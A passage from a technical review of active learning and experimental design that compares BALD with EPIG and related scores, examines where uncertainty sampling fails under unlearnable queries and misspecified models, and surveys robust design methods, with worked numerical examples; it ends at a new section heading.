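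The difference from visual question answering is better explained by whether the examples are learnable. The network can already represent the shape of a duck, so a label on the duck in the forest can make it rely on that shape, whereas no label gave the 2021 models a way to read a sign. Pretraining alone can't explain the difference, because LXMERT was pretrained too and still did worse than random choice on VQA-Sports.

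Finding such examples may not be enough if training makes poor use of them. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with 4,500 labels and added 100 at a time. On pictures that pair a digit with an object, 35.8% of the queries chosen by low confidence broke the misleading pattern, compared with 3.6% of random ones. Accuracy on pictures that broke the pattern rose from 25.4% to 40.6%. But on a set of online comments, ordinary training reached about 40% whether queries were chosen by low confidence or at random.

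They argue that a small batch is diluted, since 100 new examples make up only 2% of the training set, and that a large network can simply memorise it. Their method uses the batch as a test during training instead:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{old}}(\theta) + L_{\text{new}}\big(\theta - \eta\nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\big).$$

The second term is the loss on the new queries after one training step, of size $\eta$, on the old data. The network therefore does well only if what it learns from the old data also works on the exceptions. With low-confidence queries, the method raised accuracy from 40.6% to 53.3% on the paired pictures and from about 40% to 58% on the comments. It still depends on informative queries, and it could plausibly do harm if they were unlearnable, because it gives them more influence.

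Uncertainty sampling can also miss exceptions, as it did in the search for hate speech. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, point out that a model that relies on the background may be confidently wrong about a duck in a forest. They score sources of data, such as hospitals or regions, by the average uncertainty of their examples. On coloured digits, where colour is the misleading feature, their best method reached 70% accuracy on the worst-performing group with 106 labels. Ordinary entropy sampling needed 736, but it still did better than random selection, which never reached 70%. This fits with what Tamkin and colleagues found.

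Scoring by source, however, could again lead the learner to use up its whole budget on unlearnable examples. The score is the average entropy given the parameters, which BALD subtracts as noise, so a source full of such examples would keep a high score.

### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the 2021 experiment on current models. The closest study, *Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested four newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA, using VQA-2 and a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs. Its selection method was more accurate than least-confidence sampling, one of the baselines, with all four models. But the study didn't compare least-confidence sampling with random choice, so its results don't show whether least-confidence sampling still fails.

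Lan and colleagues did find a different group of unhelpful questions, those that people had answered but said they were unsure about. Models trained on these questions did worst, and adding them to the others lowered accuracy. This result depends heavily on the measure of accuracy. They used a score that gives less credit for answers people were unsure of, and the differences were marginal under the standard score.

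Some questions that the 2021 models couldn't learn to answer are easy for people. A person can easily read a word on a car, and current models usually can too, so a learner should no longer make useless queries about questions of that kind. Questions that need outside knowledge or several steps of reasoning should also be less of an obstacle. But "What is on the shelf?" will stay uncertain however good the model is, because it could refer to any object on the shelf.

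## Information about predictions instead of parameters

Labelling an input is a waste if the model will never have to handle inputs like it, even when the label is learnable. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that BALD picks such inputs because it scores them by how much information their labels would give about the parameters, whether or not that information would change a prediction that someone needs. Their alternative, EPIG, measures information about the predictions instead. It greatly reduces the tendency to pick remote inputs, but someone has to specify in advance which predictions matter.

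### Unlimited information about the wrong thing

A straight line's slope and intercept determine all its predictions, so better estimates of them improve predictions almost everywhere. But a learner using a Gaussian process or a large neural network can become much more certain about one part of the function without improving its predictions elsewhere.

Bickford Smith and colleagues show how far this can go. Their model is a Gaussian process with kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2}$ and a noise variance of 1, and the only predictions of interest are those between 0 and 1. The learner takes $n$ readings, at $n, 2n, \ldots, n^2$, so a larger $n$ means more readings at greater distances. These readings are almost independent of one another. Each has a variance of 2, half of it noise, and so adds $\tfrac12\ln2\approx0.35$ nats to BALD. What they reveal about the value at $x=1$ depends almost entirely on the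 nearest reading, and it soon vanishes:

| $n$ | Readings at | BALD (nats) | Information about the value at 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 4 | 0.69 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9 | 1.04 | 0.00008 |
| 10 | 10, 20, …, 100 | 3.47 | less than $10^{-70}$ |

As $n$ grows, BALD tends to infinity and the useful information tends to zero. In this model, every point far from earlier readings scores the same 0.35 nats, so BALD doesn't strictly favor these settings. But a first reading between 0 and 1 scores no higher, so BALD doesn't favor taking one either.

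### How EPIG works

EPIG scores a candidate $x$ by how much its label $y$ should reduce uncertainty about the label $y_*$ of another input, $x_*$, which comes at random from the target distribution:

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\Big[H[y_*|x_*] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[y_*|x_*,x,y]\big]\Big].$$

The part in the large brackets is the mutual information between the two labels. It is zero if, under the current model, knowing one label wouldn't help predict the other.

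Computed as written, this would require a trial update for every candidate and every possible label, as in Roy and McCallum's method. For classification, Bickford Smith and colleagues use an estimate that needs only predictions:

1. Draw $K$ plausible parameter settings $\theta_i$ and $M$ target inputs.
2. For the candidate and one target input, estimate the probability of each pair of labels as $\hat p(y,y_*) = \frac1K\sum_i p(y|x,\theta_i)\,p(y_*|x_*,\theta_i)$.
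3. Compare this table of probabilities with the one that independent labels would give, which yields the mutual information.
4. Repeat for the other target inputs and take the average.

The computation per candidate grows with $M\times K$ for EPIG, where $M$ is the number of target inputs, but only with $K$ for BALD. With 100 target inputs, EPIG therefore takes roughly 100 times as much computation. For numerical outcomes without an exact formula, the two take about the same amount.

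In the first section's example, an input had a BALD score of 0.71 bits because half of the plausible settings gave it 95% and the other half 5%. Suppose that some target inputs split the settings in the same way, while all the settings agree about the rest. The input's label then gives 0.55 bits of information about each target input that splits the settings and none about the others. EPIG averages over the target inputs, so it is 0.055 bits if one in ten splits the settings and practically zero if one in a billion does.

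*Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth, 2024) proves that EPIG can never exceed BALD. In these models, one label gives information about another only through the parameters, so it can't reveal more about a prediction than about the parameters. The paper describes EPIG as a "filtered" version of BALD.

Choosing the input with the highest EPIG is equivalent to choosing the one whose label would, by the model's estimate, lead to the lowest log loss on target inputs. Roy and McCallum had the same aim, and EPIG shares their method's main weakness, which is that the model estimates its own error.

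### One prediction from a straight line

Take the line $y=a+bx$ again, with unit priors and unit noise, and suppose that the only prediction needed is the outcome at $x=1$. That outcome has a variance of 3. A reading at $x$ has a variance of $2+x^2$, and its covariance with the outcome at 1 is $1+x$. For bell-shaped predictions EPIG has an exact formula, which here becomes

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = -\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1-\frac{(1+x)^2}{3(2+x^2)}\right).$$

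| Query at | BALD (nats) | EPIG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 2.31 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.21 |

EPIG is highest at $x=2$, whether the permitted range ends at 10 or at a million, while BALD is always highest at an end of the range. A reading at $x=-1$ doesn't help predict $a+b$ because it measures $a-b$, which is unrelated to $a+b$ under these priors.

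The best first query is at 2, even though a reading at 1 would measure exactly the right combination of $a$ and $b$. Noise makes up a third of the variance of a reading at 1. A reading at 2 gives the slope too much weight, but its signal is stronger relative to the noise. In general, the best first query is at $1+\sigma^2$, so it moves further out as readings get noisier and would be at 1 if there were no noise. Every later query is at 1.

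If the true relationship is a straight line, EPIG's more restrained choice of inputs helps very little. After two readings, the model variance at $x=1$ is 0.333 with EPIG and 0.338 with BALD.

The choice matters far more if the line is the wrong model. Suppose the true function is $y=x^2$ and the readings happen to contain no error. BALD's readings at 10 and −10 are both 100, and the fitted line predicts about 67 at $x=1$, where the true value is 1. EPIG's readings at 2 and 1 give a prediction of 1.67. EPIG doesn't account for curvature either, but its readings are close enough to the target that the curvature causes less error.

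### Larger pools and worse choices

Bickford Smith and colleagues first compared the two scores on a simulated problem with two coordinates and two labels, separated by an S-shaped boundary. The model was a Gaussian process classifier. Each run started with four labels and ended with 50, and they averaged 100 runs. With a pool of 100,000 inputs, BALD did far worse than random choice and EPIG did far better than BALD. (They present their results as curves and don't state the accuracies.)

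They then varied the pool size from 100 to 100,000 inputs. BALD's accuracy fell as the pool grew, even though every pool came from the same distribution as the test inputs.

This happens because that distribution puts half of the inputs within about 1.1 units of the centre but a few very far out. The farthest input is typically about 5 units from the centre in a pool of 100, and about 20 in a pool of 100,000. The largest pool contains about 700 inputs more than 5 units out, 15 times as many as the labelling budget covers. In this model, points 5 units apart have a correlation of about four in a million, so labels that far out give almost no information about the centre.

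The next test used three public datasets: telescope readings, satellite images and recordings of vowels. Each run was limited to 300 labels. The models were a random forest, in which each tree served as one plausible parameter setting, and a neural network with dropout. EPIG clearly beat BALD in some of the six combinations of dataset and model and matched it in the others.

The third test used handwritten digits in three arrangements:

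| Setting | Pool | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Curated | 4,000 images of each digit | Recognise all ten digits, equally common |
| Unbalanced | 400 images each of 0–4, and 4,000 each of 5–9 | The same |
| Redundant | 4,000 images of each digit | Tell 1s from 7s |

In the redundant setting, any other digit the learner queried got the label "neither". EPIG beat BALD and random choice in all three settings, and its advantage over BALD was largest in the redundant one. It also beat predictive entropy and BADGE.

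BALD can still do well on such pools. In 2024, Bickford Smith and colleagues trained a network on unlabelled images, froze it, and used active learning only to train a small classifier on top. On redundant versions of the digits and of CIFAR-10, both BALD and EPIG then did much better than random choice. On the ordinary versions, EPIG still gave reliable gains, but BALD didn't. With the digits, BALD convincingly beat random choice in only two of four combinations of network and classifier.

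They suggest that the frozen network helps because it already represents which images are alike, and EPIG uses these similarities to estimate how much one label reveals about another. A small classifier is also easier to update accurately. Both scores assume an exact Bayesian update after each label, and training a large network only roughly approximates one.

### The joint version, JEPIG

EPIG gets much more expensive when the learner picks several inputs at once, because it has to consider the labels of the whole batch together with each target label. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021) had proposed a way round this in *Test Distribution—Aware Active Learning*, two years before the main EPIG paper. Their joint expected predictive information gain, or JEPIG, treats a set of unlabelled evaluation inputs as a whole:

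$$\mathrm{JEPIG}(x) = \mathrm{BALD}(x) - \mathrm{BALD}(x\,|\,\text{evaluation labels}).$$

The second term is the BALD score that $x$ would have if the learner knew the labels of all the evaluation inputs. For a remote input, those labels don't change the score, so the two terms cancel. For a relevant input, the second term is small, so subtracting it leaves most of the original score.

Because the learner doesn't know the evaluation labels, Kirsch and colleagues train a second model on the first model's predictions for the evaluation inputs and use it to estimate the second term. This adds a training run to each round but avoids a separate calculation for each target.

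The experiments testing JEPIG added junk to the pool, such as pictures of clothes when the task was to recognise digits. JEPIG was more accurate than BALD in all four experiments with digits and clothes, and queried less junk in three of them. In similar experiments with CIFAR-10 and photographs of house numbers, it was more accurate in all but one combination. Each result is an average of only five runs.

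JEPIG also beat BALD on digits without junk, which is harder to explain. The evaluation set there was the whole unlabelled pool, which includes the candidates. According to Kirsch and colleagues' analysis, the two scores are identical in that case, so JEPIG's advantage presumably came from the approximation.

That equivalence shows how JEPIG and EPIG differ. Suppose the targets are 100 places in a building, including the sealed cupboard from the section on sensors. JEPIG's joint score gives a sensor in the cupboard full credit for removing the cupboard's own uncertainty. EPIG averages over the targets, so it gives only a hundredth of that credit, while a sensor in a room also gets some credit for reducing uncertainty about each neighbouring room. A joint score therefore doesn't protect against querying outliers that are themselves targets.

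### When the learner can't query its targets

The inputs where the learner needs predictions may be impossible to label. Kirsch and colleagues give the example of complex human proteins, whose structure is hard to determine, while simpler proteins are easier to crystallise and measure. *Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation by separating the target space, where the learner needs predictions, from the sample space, where it may take measurements.

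"Transductive" refers to a principle of the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, which *Active Few-Shot Fine-Tuning* (2024) quotes: "do not solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". Hübotter and colleagues analyse two rules that follow this principle. One picks the measurement that gives the most joint information about the targets. The other extends Cohn and colleagues' criterion and minimises the total variance at the targets.

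For a Gaussian process with a known kernel, they prove that after $n$ queries the variance at a target $x$ satisfies

$$s_n^2(x) \le \eta^2(x) + C\,\frac{\gamma(n)}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first term, $\eta^2(x)$, is the variance that would remain even if the learner knew the function everywhere it may measure. If the only permitted site has a correlation of 0.5 with the target and both start with a variance of 1, then $\eta^2$ is 0.75, and no number of readings can reduce the variance further. In the second term, $C$ is a constant and $\gamma(n)$ is the most information about the targets that any $n$ permitted readings could give. For common kernels this term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. A smaller target space has a smaller $\gamma$, so the guarantee improves faster.

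The proof assumes diminishing returns, which Krause and colleagues showed can fail when there is a single target. Hübotter and colleagues extend the argument to cases where the assumption holds only approximately.

How far outside the target region the learner should measure depends on how smooth the function is. With a very smooth kernel, readings outside the region help the learner estimate how the function is changing at the region's boundary. With a rough kernel, they add nothing if the learner can measure everywhere inside the region.

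Hübotter and colleagues also applied the rules to fine-tuning image classifiers. The learner received unlabelled pictures from ten of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100 and selected training images from the full set. Both rules beat random choice and all the competing methods. Choosing the images most similar to the targets worked well at first but fell behind when the learner selected images in batches, because it kept finding near-duplicates. The joint-information rule found images from the wanted categories at more than twice the rate. Because the candidate images already had labels, the experiment tested how well the rules choose training data, not whether they reduce labelling.

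### How much of the gain comes from knowing the targets

*When, Where, How* (Frey, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the value of knowing the targets from the value of the information formula. It uses tabular foundation models, which predict missing entries in a table from the labelled rows they receive as input, without further training. To test a hypothetical label, the program adds a row to the input and runs the model again. This makes the trial updates in EPIG's definition practical to compute, and Frey calls the resulting method EPIC.

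Frey tested EPIC on 20 datasets with up to 100 labels each and measured accuracy with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Once all the labels were used, EPIC averaged 0.578, compared with 0.549 for a method that combines uncertainty with variety and 0.536 for random choice.

A much simpler rule did almost as well as EPIC. It labels the pool row nearest to each of the target inputs about which the model is least certain. It averaged 0.570, which was not statistically significantly different from EPIC, and took about an eighth of the computing time. Even labelling the rows nearest to randomly chosen targets beat labelling random rows on average over the whole run, although this advantage disappeared with a second model. Most of EPIC's benefit therefore seems to come from labelling rows near uncertain targets, and less from calculating the information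 exactly.

The method that included variety led for roughly the first 40 labels. The simple rule overtook it at about 50 labels, and EPIC did so at about 60. Both rules trailed at first because a model with very few labels can't identify which targets are uncertain or which labels would help. Frey did not test switching between the methods.

### Choosing the target distribution

All of these methods need a sample of the inputs on which the model will be used. Without one, the learner can use the pool itself as the target. Bickford Smith and colleagues tried this in the three digit-classification settings, and EPIG still performed well, even in the redundant setting, where 80% of the pool was irrelevant to the task. A remote input tends to score poorly even then, because its label gives little information about predictions for most of the pool.

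If we know how common each class is in the target, the learner can do better than this by reweighting the pool. In the redundant setting, 1s make up 10% of the pool but 50% of the target. An image to which the model assigns a 90% probability of being a 1 gets a weight of about $0.9\times0.5/0.1=4.5$ when the learner draws target inputs. The weights depend on the current model, so they may be poor in the first few rounds.

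Throwing out untypical inputs before using BALD would be simpler, but it can discard the most useful ones. In the straight-line example, the only target was $x=1$, so the target density at $x=2$ was zero, yet $x=2$ was the best place to measure. Bickford Smith and colleagues make the same point about images, where an unusual candidate may share features with the targets. They add that density can be a poor guide to which high-dimensional inputs are unusual.

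Choosing too narrow a target leaves predictions elsewhere uncertain. A learner that targets only the prediction at $x=1$ measures once at 2 and then always at 1. If someone later needs a prediction at $x=10$, the model variance there is still above 27, however many readings the learner has taken. Two readings at the ends of the range would have reduced it to 0.83. The high variance at least shows that the prediction is uncertain, but a learner that never measures beyond its targets also can't detect that the relationship bends at 5.

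A learner can also target something other than an ordinary prediction. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) applies the idea to estimating how much a treatment changes the outcome for different people. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) derives a weighted version in which some outcomes count more than others, as they might when missing a disease is worse than a false alarm.

Choosing queries this way still depends on the model's assumptions about which inputs are related. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG for Gaussian processes reduces uncertainty about the targets but doesn't account for how a query helps learn the kernel's settings, which determine which queries look relevant. With the kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2}$, a reading 2 units from the target has a correlation of 0.02 with it and looks almost worthless. If the function really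 varies half as fast, the correlation is 0.37, and the learner is missing a useful measurement.

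## Materials unlike the training data, and models that are wrong

Every score described so far relies on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. But a learner that queries where it is most uncertain tends to choose inputs far from its training data, where that estimate is least reliable.

### Leaving out an element

Dale, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Active Learning Fails*, studied the problem with a database of materials whose properties other researchers had already computed from quantum mechanics. The models had to predict each material's formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) and bandgap (which largely determines whether a material conducts electricity).

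The main model was ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a material as a graph of atoms and bonds. One version was trained on about 56,000 materials, none containing fluorine, and another on a similar number, none containing iron. Earlier work had found that ALIGNN predicts poorly for materials containing fluorine when its training data has none, but predicts well for materials containing iron when iron is left out, so iron served as the control. The table gives the average error in predicted formation energy, in electronvolts per atom.

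| Property | Element left out | Error on new materials without that element | Error on materials containing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy | Fluorine | 0.036 | 1.091 |
| Formation energy | Iron | 0.037 | 0.064 |
| Bandgap | Fluorine | 0.137 | 1.244 |
| Bandgap | Iron | 0.155 | 0.171 |

For fluorine compounds, both sets of predictions were worse than giving every compound the group's average value. Yet the second network's training data had as little iron as the first network's had fluorine. A rule based only on unfamiliar elements would have treated the two cases alike.

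### Two error bars and two corrections

Dale and colleagues estimated the network's uncertainty in two ways. The first was the standard deviation of the predictions from five networks trained from different random starts. The second needed only one trained network. They shifted its weights along two directions, kept the versions whose training error stayed below 0.1, fitted a normal distribution to their weights and drew more networks from it. Some networks that met the 0.1 threshold were rather poor, so the second method gave wider error bars.

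The error bars from the five networks were too short to reach the true values for fluorine compounds. Disagreement among the networks can't reveal an error they all share. If all five predict about −1 for a compound whose true value is −2.5, their standard deviation is close to zero.

The usual correction is calibration, which adjusts the error bars until, for example, 90% of true values fall inside the 90% intervals. Dale and colleagues tried one version that multiplies every uncertainty by a constant and adds another. Their second version trains a small neural network to turn a prediction and its uncertainty into a corrected uncertainty. They tuned both on materials without the missing element, because a real learner wouldn't yet have the answers for materials that contain it.

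This may not help. Suppose that errors on familiar materials are twice as large as the error bars, so calibration doubles every bar. A fluorine compound's error bar goes from 0.05 to 0.10, which is still ten times too small if the true error is 1. A second compound's goes from 0.08 to 0.16, so it still ranks above the first. Multiplying every error bar by the same positive constant never changes the ranking, so the learner makes the same queries. In the actual runs, results with this correction were close to those without it.

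The small neural network can change how compounds are ranked by uncertainty. When formation energy was predicted by a model trained without fluorine, the network almost eliminated the miscalibration on familiar materials, but the simpler correction generalised slightly better to fluorine compounds. Calibration sometimes made the queries worse, and Dale and colleagues suggest this happened because it moved the more uncertain compounds down the ranking in favour of more typical ones.

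### Random choice against the most uncertain compounds

For the active learning runs, they set aside a fifth of the compounds containing the missing element as a test set. The rest, about 870 fluorine compounds or 653 iron compounds, formed the pool. They added between 5% and 100% of the pool to the training data, either at random or in order of uncertainty, and repeated each run five times. They also tested random forests and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees, using the disagreement between the two as the uncertainty.

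| Task | ALIGNN | Random forest and XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Formation energy, fluorine | Random choice as good or better until 20% of the pool was in use, and until about 50% against the single-network estimate | Random choice as good or better |
| Formation energy, iron | Five-network estimate slightly ahead, within the error bars; single-network estimate no better than random | Random choice as good or better |
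| Bandgap, fluorine | No uncertainty method beat random choice | No uncertainty method beat random choice |
| Bandgap, iron | Most uncertainty methods ahead on average, but error bars overlapped | Uncertainty ahead once 20% of the pool was in use |

These tests were retrospective, with the answers already in the database. The table covers two properties and two missing elements, which is too few to show that uncertainty fails for materials in general.

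In the paper's title, poor uncertainty estimates "might be the problem", and that caution is justified because other explanations are possible. The test compounds came from the same group as the pool, so random queries automatically resembled them. The most uncertain compounds may have been too unusual to help predict the rest, in which case even accurate uncertainty estimates would have led to poor queries. The choice of compounds may also have mattered less than having some at all. In the fluorine runs, ALIGNN's error on formation energy fell from about 0.3 to 0.06, but even 0.3 is far below the 1.09 of a network that had seen no fluorine. Most of the improvement apparently came from the first few dozen compounds, whichever rule chose them.

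### Collecting evidence for the wrong curve

ALIGNN is flexible enough to fit fluorine compounds once it has examples. In a misspecified model, by contrast, no parameter setting matches how the data arise. More data won't fix this mismatch, and the learner's choice of data can hide it.

Suppose the true relationship is $y = x^2/10$, the permitted range runs from 0 to 10, and each reading has noise with a standard deviation of 1. A learner that assumes a straight line takes 50 readings at each end. The readings average about 0 and 10, so the fitted line is $y = x$. At the midpoint it predicts 5, with a standard error of 0.1. The true value there is 2.5, so the prediction is wrong by 25 standard errors at the point where its error bar is narrowest.

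As Box and Draper's objection implies, the error can't be detected from the readings. One reading in the middle wouldn't correct the fit. A value of 2.5 there would lower the line by only 0.025 and make the error bar slightly narrower. The learner needs both readings in the middle and a model that can fit a curve.

Sloman and colleagues call the resulting damage active learning bias. They measure loss as the negative log of the probability that the model gives to fresh readings from the whole range. The bias is the proportion by which this loss exceeds the loss of the best model in the assumed family. In this example, the best straight line is $y = x - 1.67$, with a loss of 1.70. The line fitted at the ends has a loss of 3.09, 82% higher.

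They also found the bias in a problem where the answers affect later queries. The learner predicted whether a person would accept a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, and it chose its questions from 200 such gambles. It assumed expected utility theory, in which people weight each payoff by its actual probability. The simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory instead, so they distorted the probabilities and could give losses up to twice the weight of gains. Over 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 questions each, questions chosen by information gain led to worse predictions than random ones. When the simulated people did follow expected utility theory, the learner reached the best fit faster with the chosen questions than with random ones.

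### Assuming more noise

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that readings are noisier than they are. In the example of the curve, this changes the losses as follows:

| Assumed standard deviation of the noise | Loss of the line fitted at the ends | Loss of the best line | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.09 | 1.70 | 82% |
| 2 | 2.15 | 1.81 | 19% |
| 10 | 3.24 | 3.23 | 0.4% |

The prediction at the midpoint is still 5 in every row. Doubling the assumed noise helps because the wider predictions allow for some of the line's error. With ten times the noise, the bias almost disappears, but only because the best line's predictions have become just as vague. The loss is then higher than it was with the bias.

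In Sloman and colleagues' tests on a straight line, extra noise reduced the bias almost as much when the learner's original settings were kept as when they were changed. In logistic regression, the extra noise reduced the bias but never removed it completely.

### Allowing for a wrong prior

Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, change the score. They rank each experiment by its information gain under the least favourable prior within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the stated one. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

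Their example is a doctor with two blood tests for a condition that a patient has a 50% chance of having. Test A almost never misses the condition but gives a false positive for half of patients without it. Test B is wrong 18.4% of the time, whether or not the patient has the condition. Both have an expected information gain of 0.22 nats. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.02 allows any prior between 40% and 60%. At 40%, test A's gain falls to 0.195 nats and test B's to 0.208. Test A has the higher gain at 60%, but a doctor who wants the highest worst-case gain should choose B.

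Searching every allowed prior would be slow, so they use an approximation:

1. Draw $N$ plausible parameter settings from the stated prior.
2. For each setting, estimate $d_i$, the average information that the experiment would give if that setting were true. The mean of these values is the ordinary expected information gain.
3. Give more weight to the low values, by computing
$$\max_{\lambda>0}\left\{-\lambda\varepsilon-\lambda\log\frac1N\sum_i e^{-d_i/\lambda}\right\}.$$

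With $\varepsilon=0$, the result is the ordinary average. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the result falls towards the smallest $d_i$. Test A's score drops because it gives 0.29 nats if the patient has the condition and 0.14 if not. Test B's score stays the same because it gives 0.22 nats either way.

In a simulated preference experiment with $\varepsilon=0.2$, the robust score picked a different best design than the ordinary score did. Go and Isaac also used the method to correct rough estimates of the ordinary score in two other problems, dividing people between two groups and timing blood samples after a drug dose. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it lowered scores that a small sample had greatly exaggerated. They did not test whether the chosen designs led to better predictions, and they leave open how to set $\varepsilon$.

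The method doesn't help with the curve because it varies the prior over slopes and intercepts but treats the relationship between parameters and readings as certain. Every prior it includes is therefore a prior over straight lines.

### Discounting suspect outcomes

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, change how the learner updates its beliefs as well as how it scores designs. Ordinary Bayesian updating multiplies the prior by the probability of the reading. The generalised version uses a loss function instead:

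$$\pi(\theta|x,y) \propto \pi(\theta)\,e^{-\omega\,\ell_\theta(x,y)}.$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ measures how badly the parameters $\theta$ fit the reading, and the learning rate $\omega$ controls how much each reading counts. If $\ell_\theta$ is the negative log-probability of the reading and $\omega=1$, the formula gives the ordinary update. With a smaller $\omega$, the learner updates less on each reading.

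Their preferred loss also discounts surprising readings, in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(y-\gamma)^2/c^2}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the value that the learner expects and $c$ sets its tolerance. This weight enters the loss squared, so a reading $10c$ from the expected value counts for about 1% of one that matches it. The score for a design, the Gibbs expected information gain, averages the information gained over possible outcomes and gives less weight to those that the loss treats as suspect.

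They compared this with ordinary design on four simulated problems. On each problem, they tested a correct model, a model that ignored outliers, and a model with the wrong noise distribution.

| Problem | Experiments per run | $\omega$ | Result for the generalised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 10 | 1 | Similar to most other methods, which also queried extreme settings |
| Drug concentration over time | 5 | 0.2 | Worse with a correct model, often best with a wrong one |
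| Choices between baskets of goods | 10 | 0.6 | Low error in all three cases |
| Locating two signal sources | 30 | 0.4 | Better with outliers; ordinary design coped well with the wrong noise |

In the drug problem, half of the readings could be outliers. In the search for signal sources, outliers kept the ordinary method from finding both sources, while the generalised method concentrated its queries around each one. The generalised method can therefore improve the placement of queries when the answers guide the search, but it had little effect on the settings chosen for the straight line.

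None of these tests used a curve of the wrong shape, where discounting could do harm. In the earlier example, the line predicts 5 at the midpoint but a typical reading is 2.5. With $c=1$, that reading counts for about a seventh of one that matches the prediction, so the learner discounts evidence that its line is wrong. Barlas and colleagues had a related problem when they set $c$ from the model's predictive variance, which shrank so quickly that the learner treated good readings as outliers. They switched to a schedule that lowers $c$ gradually, which often worked better but has three settings to tune.

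### Planning against an adversary

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem as a game. The experimenter picks a design, and an imaginary opponent then tries to make the experiment less informative by changing how the parameters and readings arise. The size of these changes is limited, again as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unlike Go and Isaac's method, this one lets the opponent alter the relationship between parameters and readings as well as the prior.

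The solution depends on a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, with lower values for a stronger opponent. The learner raises the probability of each reading to the power $\alpha$ before updating. With $\alpha=0.1$, ten readings count as much as one would normally. For a single reading in linear regression, the score becomes

$$\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\alpha\,\frac{s^2(x)}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $s^2(x)$ is the model variance and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. This is the ordinary gain with the noise variance divided by $\alpha$. The opponent could have bent the line, but the score still rises with the model variance, so the best setting is the same for every $\alpha$.

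Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on a straight line whose noise had more extreme values than the learner assumed. With ordinary updating, choosing the best design instead of a random one cut the error in the estimated parameters from 0.682 to 0.257. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.056 lowered the error only slightly further, to 0.247. The true relationship was again a straight line, so measuring at the ends was safe.

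A second test split 100 people between groups A and B, which had different options, to estimate each option's success rate. The results varied more than the learner assumed. The comparison method in the table is the first version of Barlas and colleagues' score, which they have since revised.

| $\alpha$ | People in group A, maximin | Error | People in group A, comparison | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
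| 1 | 41 | 0.106 | 42 | 0.106 |
| 0.527 | 33 | 0.091 | 43 | 0.095 |
| 0.278 | 18 | 0.075 | 42 | 0.083 |
| 0.147 | 0 | 0.071 | 39 | 0.076 |
| 0.011 | 0 | 0.120 | 30 | 0.132 |

With more caution, the maximin design put everyone in group B. This did no harm in the simulation because the true success rates came from the learner's own prior, so it could estimate group A's rate reasonably well without testing anyone in it. If the prior were wrong, leaving a group empty could be a serious mistake. Most of the improvement seems to come from the cautious updating, not the allocation, because at $\alpha=0.147$ the comparison method kept 39 people in group A and had nearly the same error. If $\alpha$ is too low, the learner gains too little from its data and the error rises again. Abdulsamad and colleagues have no rule yet for choosing $\alpha$.

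### Readings that could reveal the curve

The first query for a straight line shows how little these methods change where the learner measures. Take the line with unit priors and unit noise from the second section, on a range from −10 to 10. The scores, in nats, are as follows:

| Method | $x=0$ | $x=5$ | $x=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary information gain | 0.35 | 1.65 | 2.31 |
| Ten times the assumed noise (standard deviation) | 0.005 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
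| Go and Isaac's score, with no limit on $\varepsilon$ | 0.10 | 1.17 | 1.82 |
| Maximin, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1.20 |

Each remedy lowers the value of a reading at 10, but 10 is still the best choice in every row. With extra noise or a lower $\alpha$, later queries also stay at the ends, because the model variance of a straight line is always highest at one end.

Other methods do change which inputs are queried. R-IDeA, by Tang, Sloman and Kaski, penalises designs that differ too much from a reference set of test inputs. But it performed poorly when Barlas and colleagues tested it. On the drug problem with a wrong model, they left it out of the main plot because its error was so much higher than the other methods'.

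Sloman and colleagues suggest exploratory trials, which are simpler. If, in the curve example, the learner takes 45 readings at each end and ten in the middle, the standard error of the slope rises by only about 5%. The middle readings would average 2.5, which is 7.5 standard errors below the line. Someone still has to notice this gap and change the model, because refitting the straight line to all 100 readings would lower the line by only 0.25. Sloman and colleagues therefore recommend running several experiments with a flexible model, such as a Gaussian process, and inspecting the results between them.

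Assuming extra noise would undermine this check. If the assumed noise were ten times as large, the same gap would be only 0.75 standard errors, and the curve would look like chance variation.

A similar check on a few randomly chosen fluorine compounds would probably have exposed the problem with the materials network, because its average error on formation energy was 30 times as large for fluorine compounds as for familiar ones. Calibrating on any number of familiar materials could not have exposed it.

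## Drug doses and engine tests, where a query can do harm

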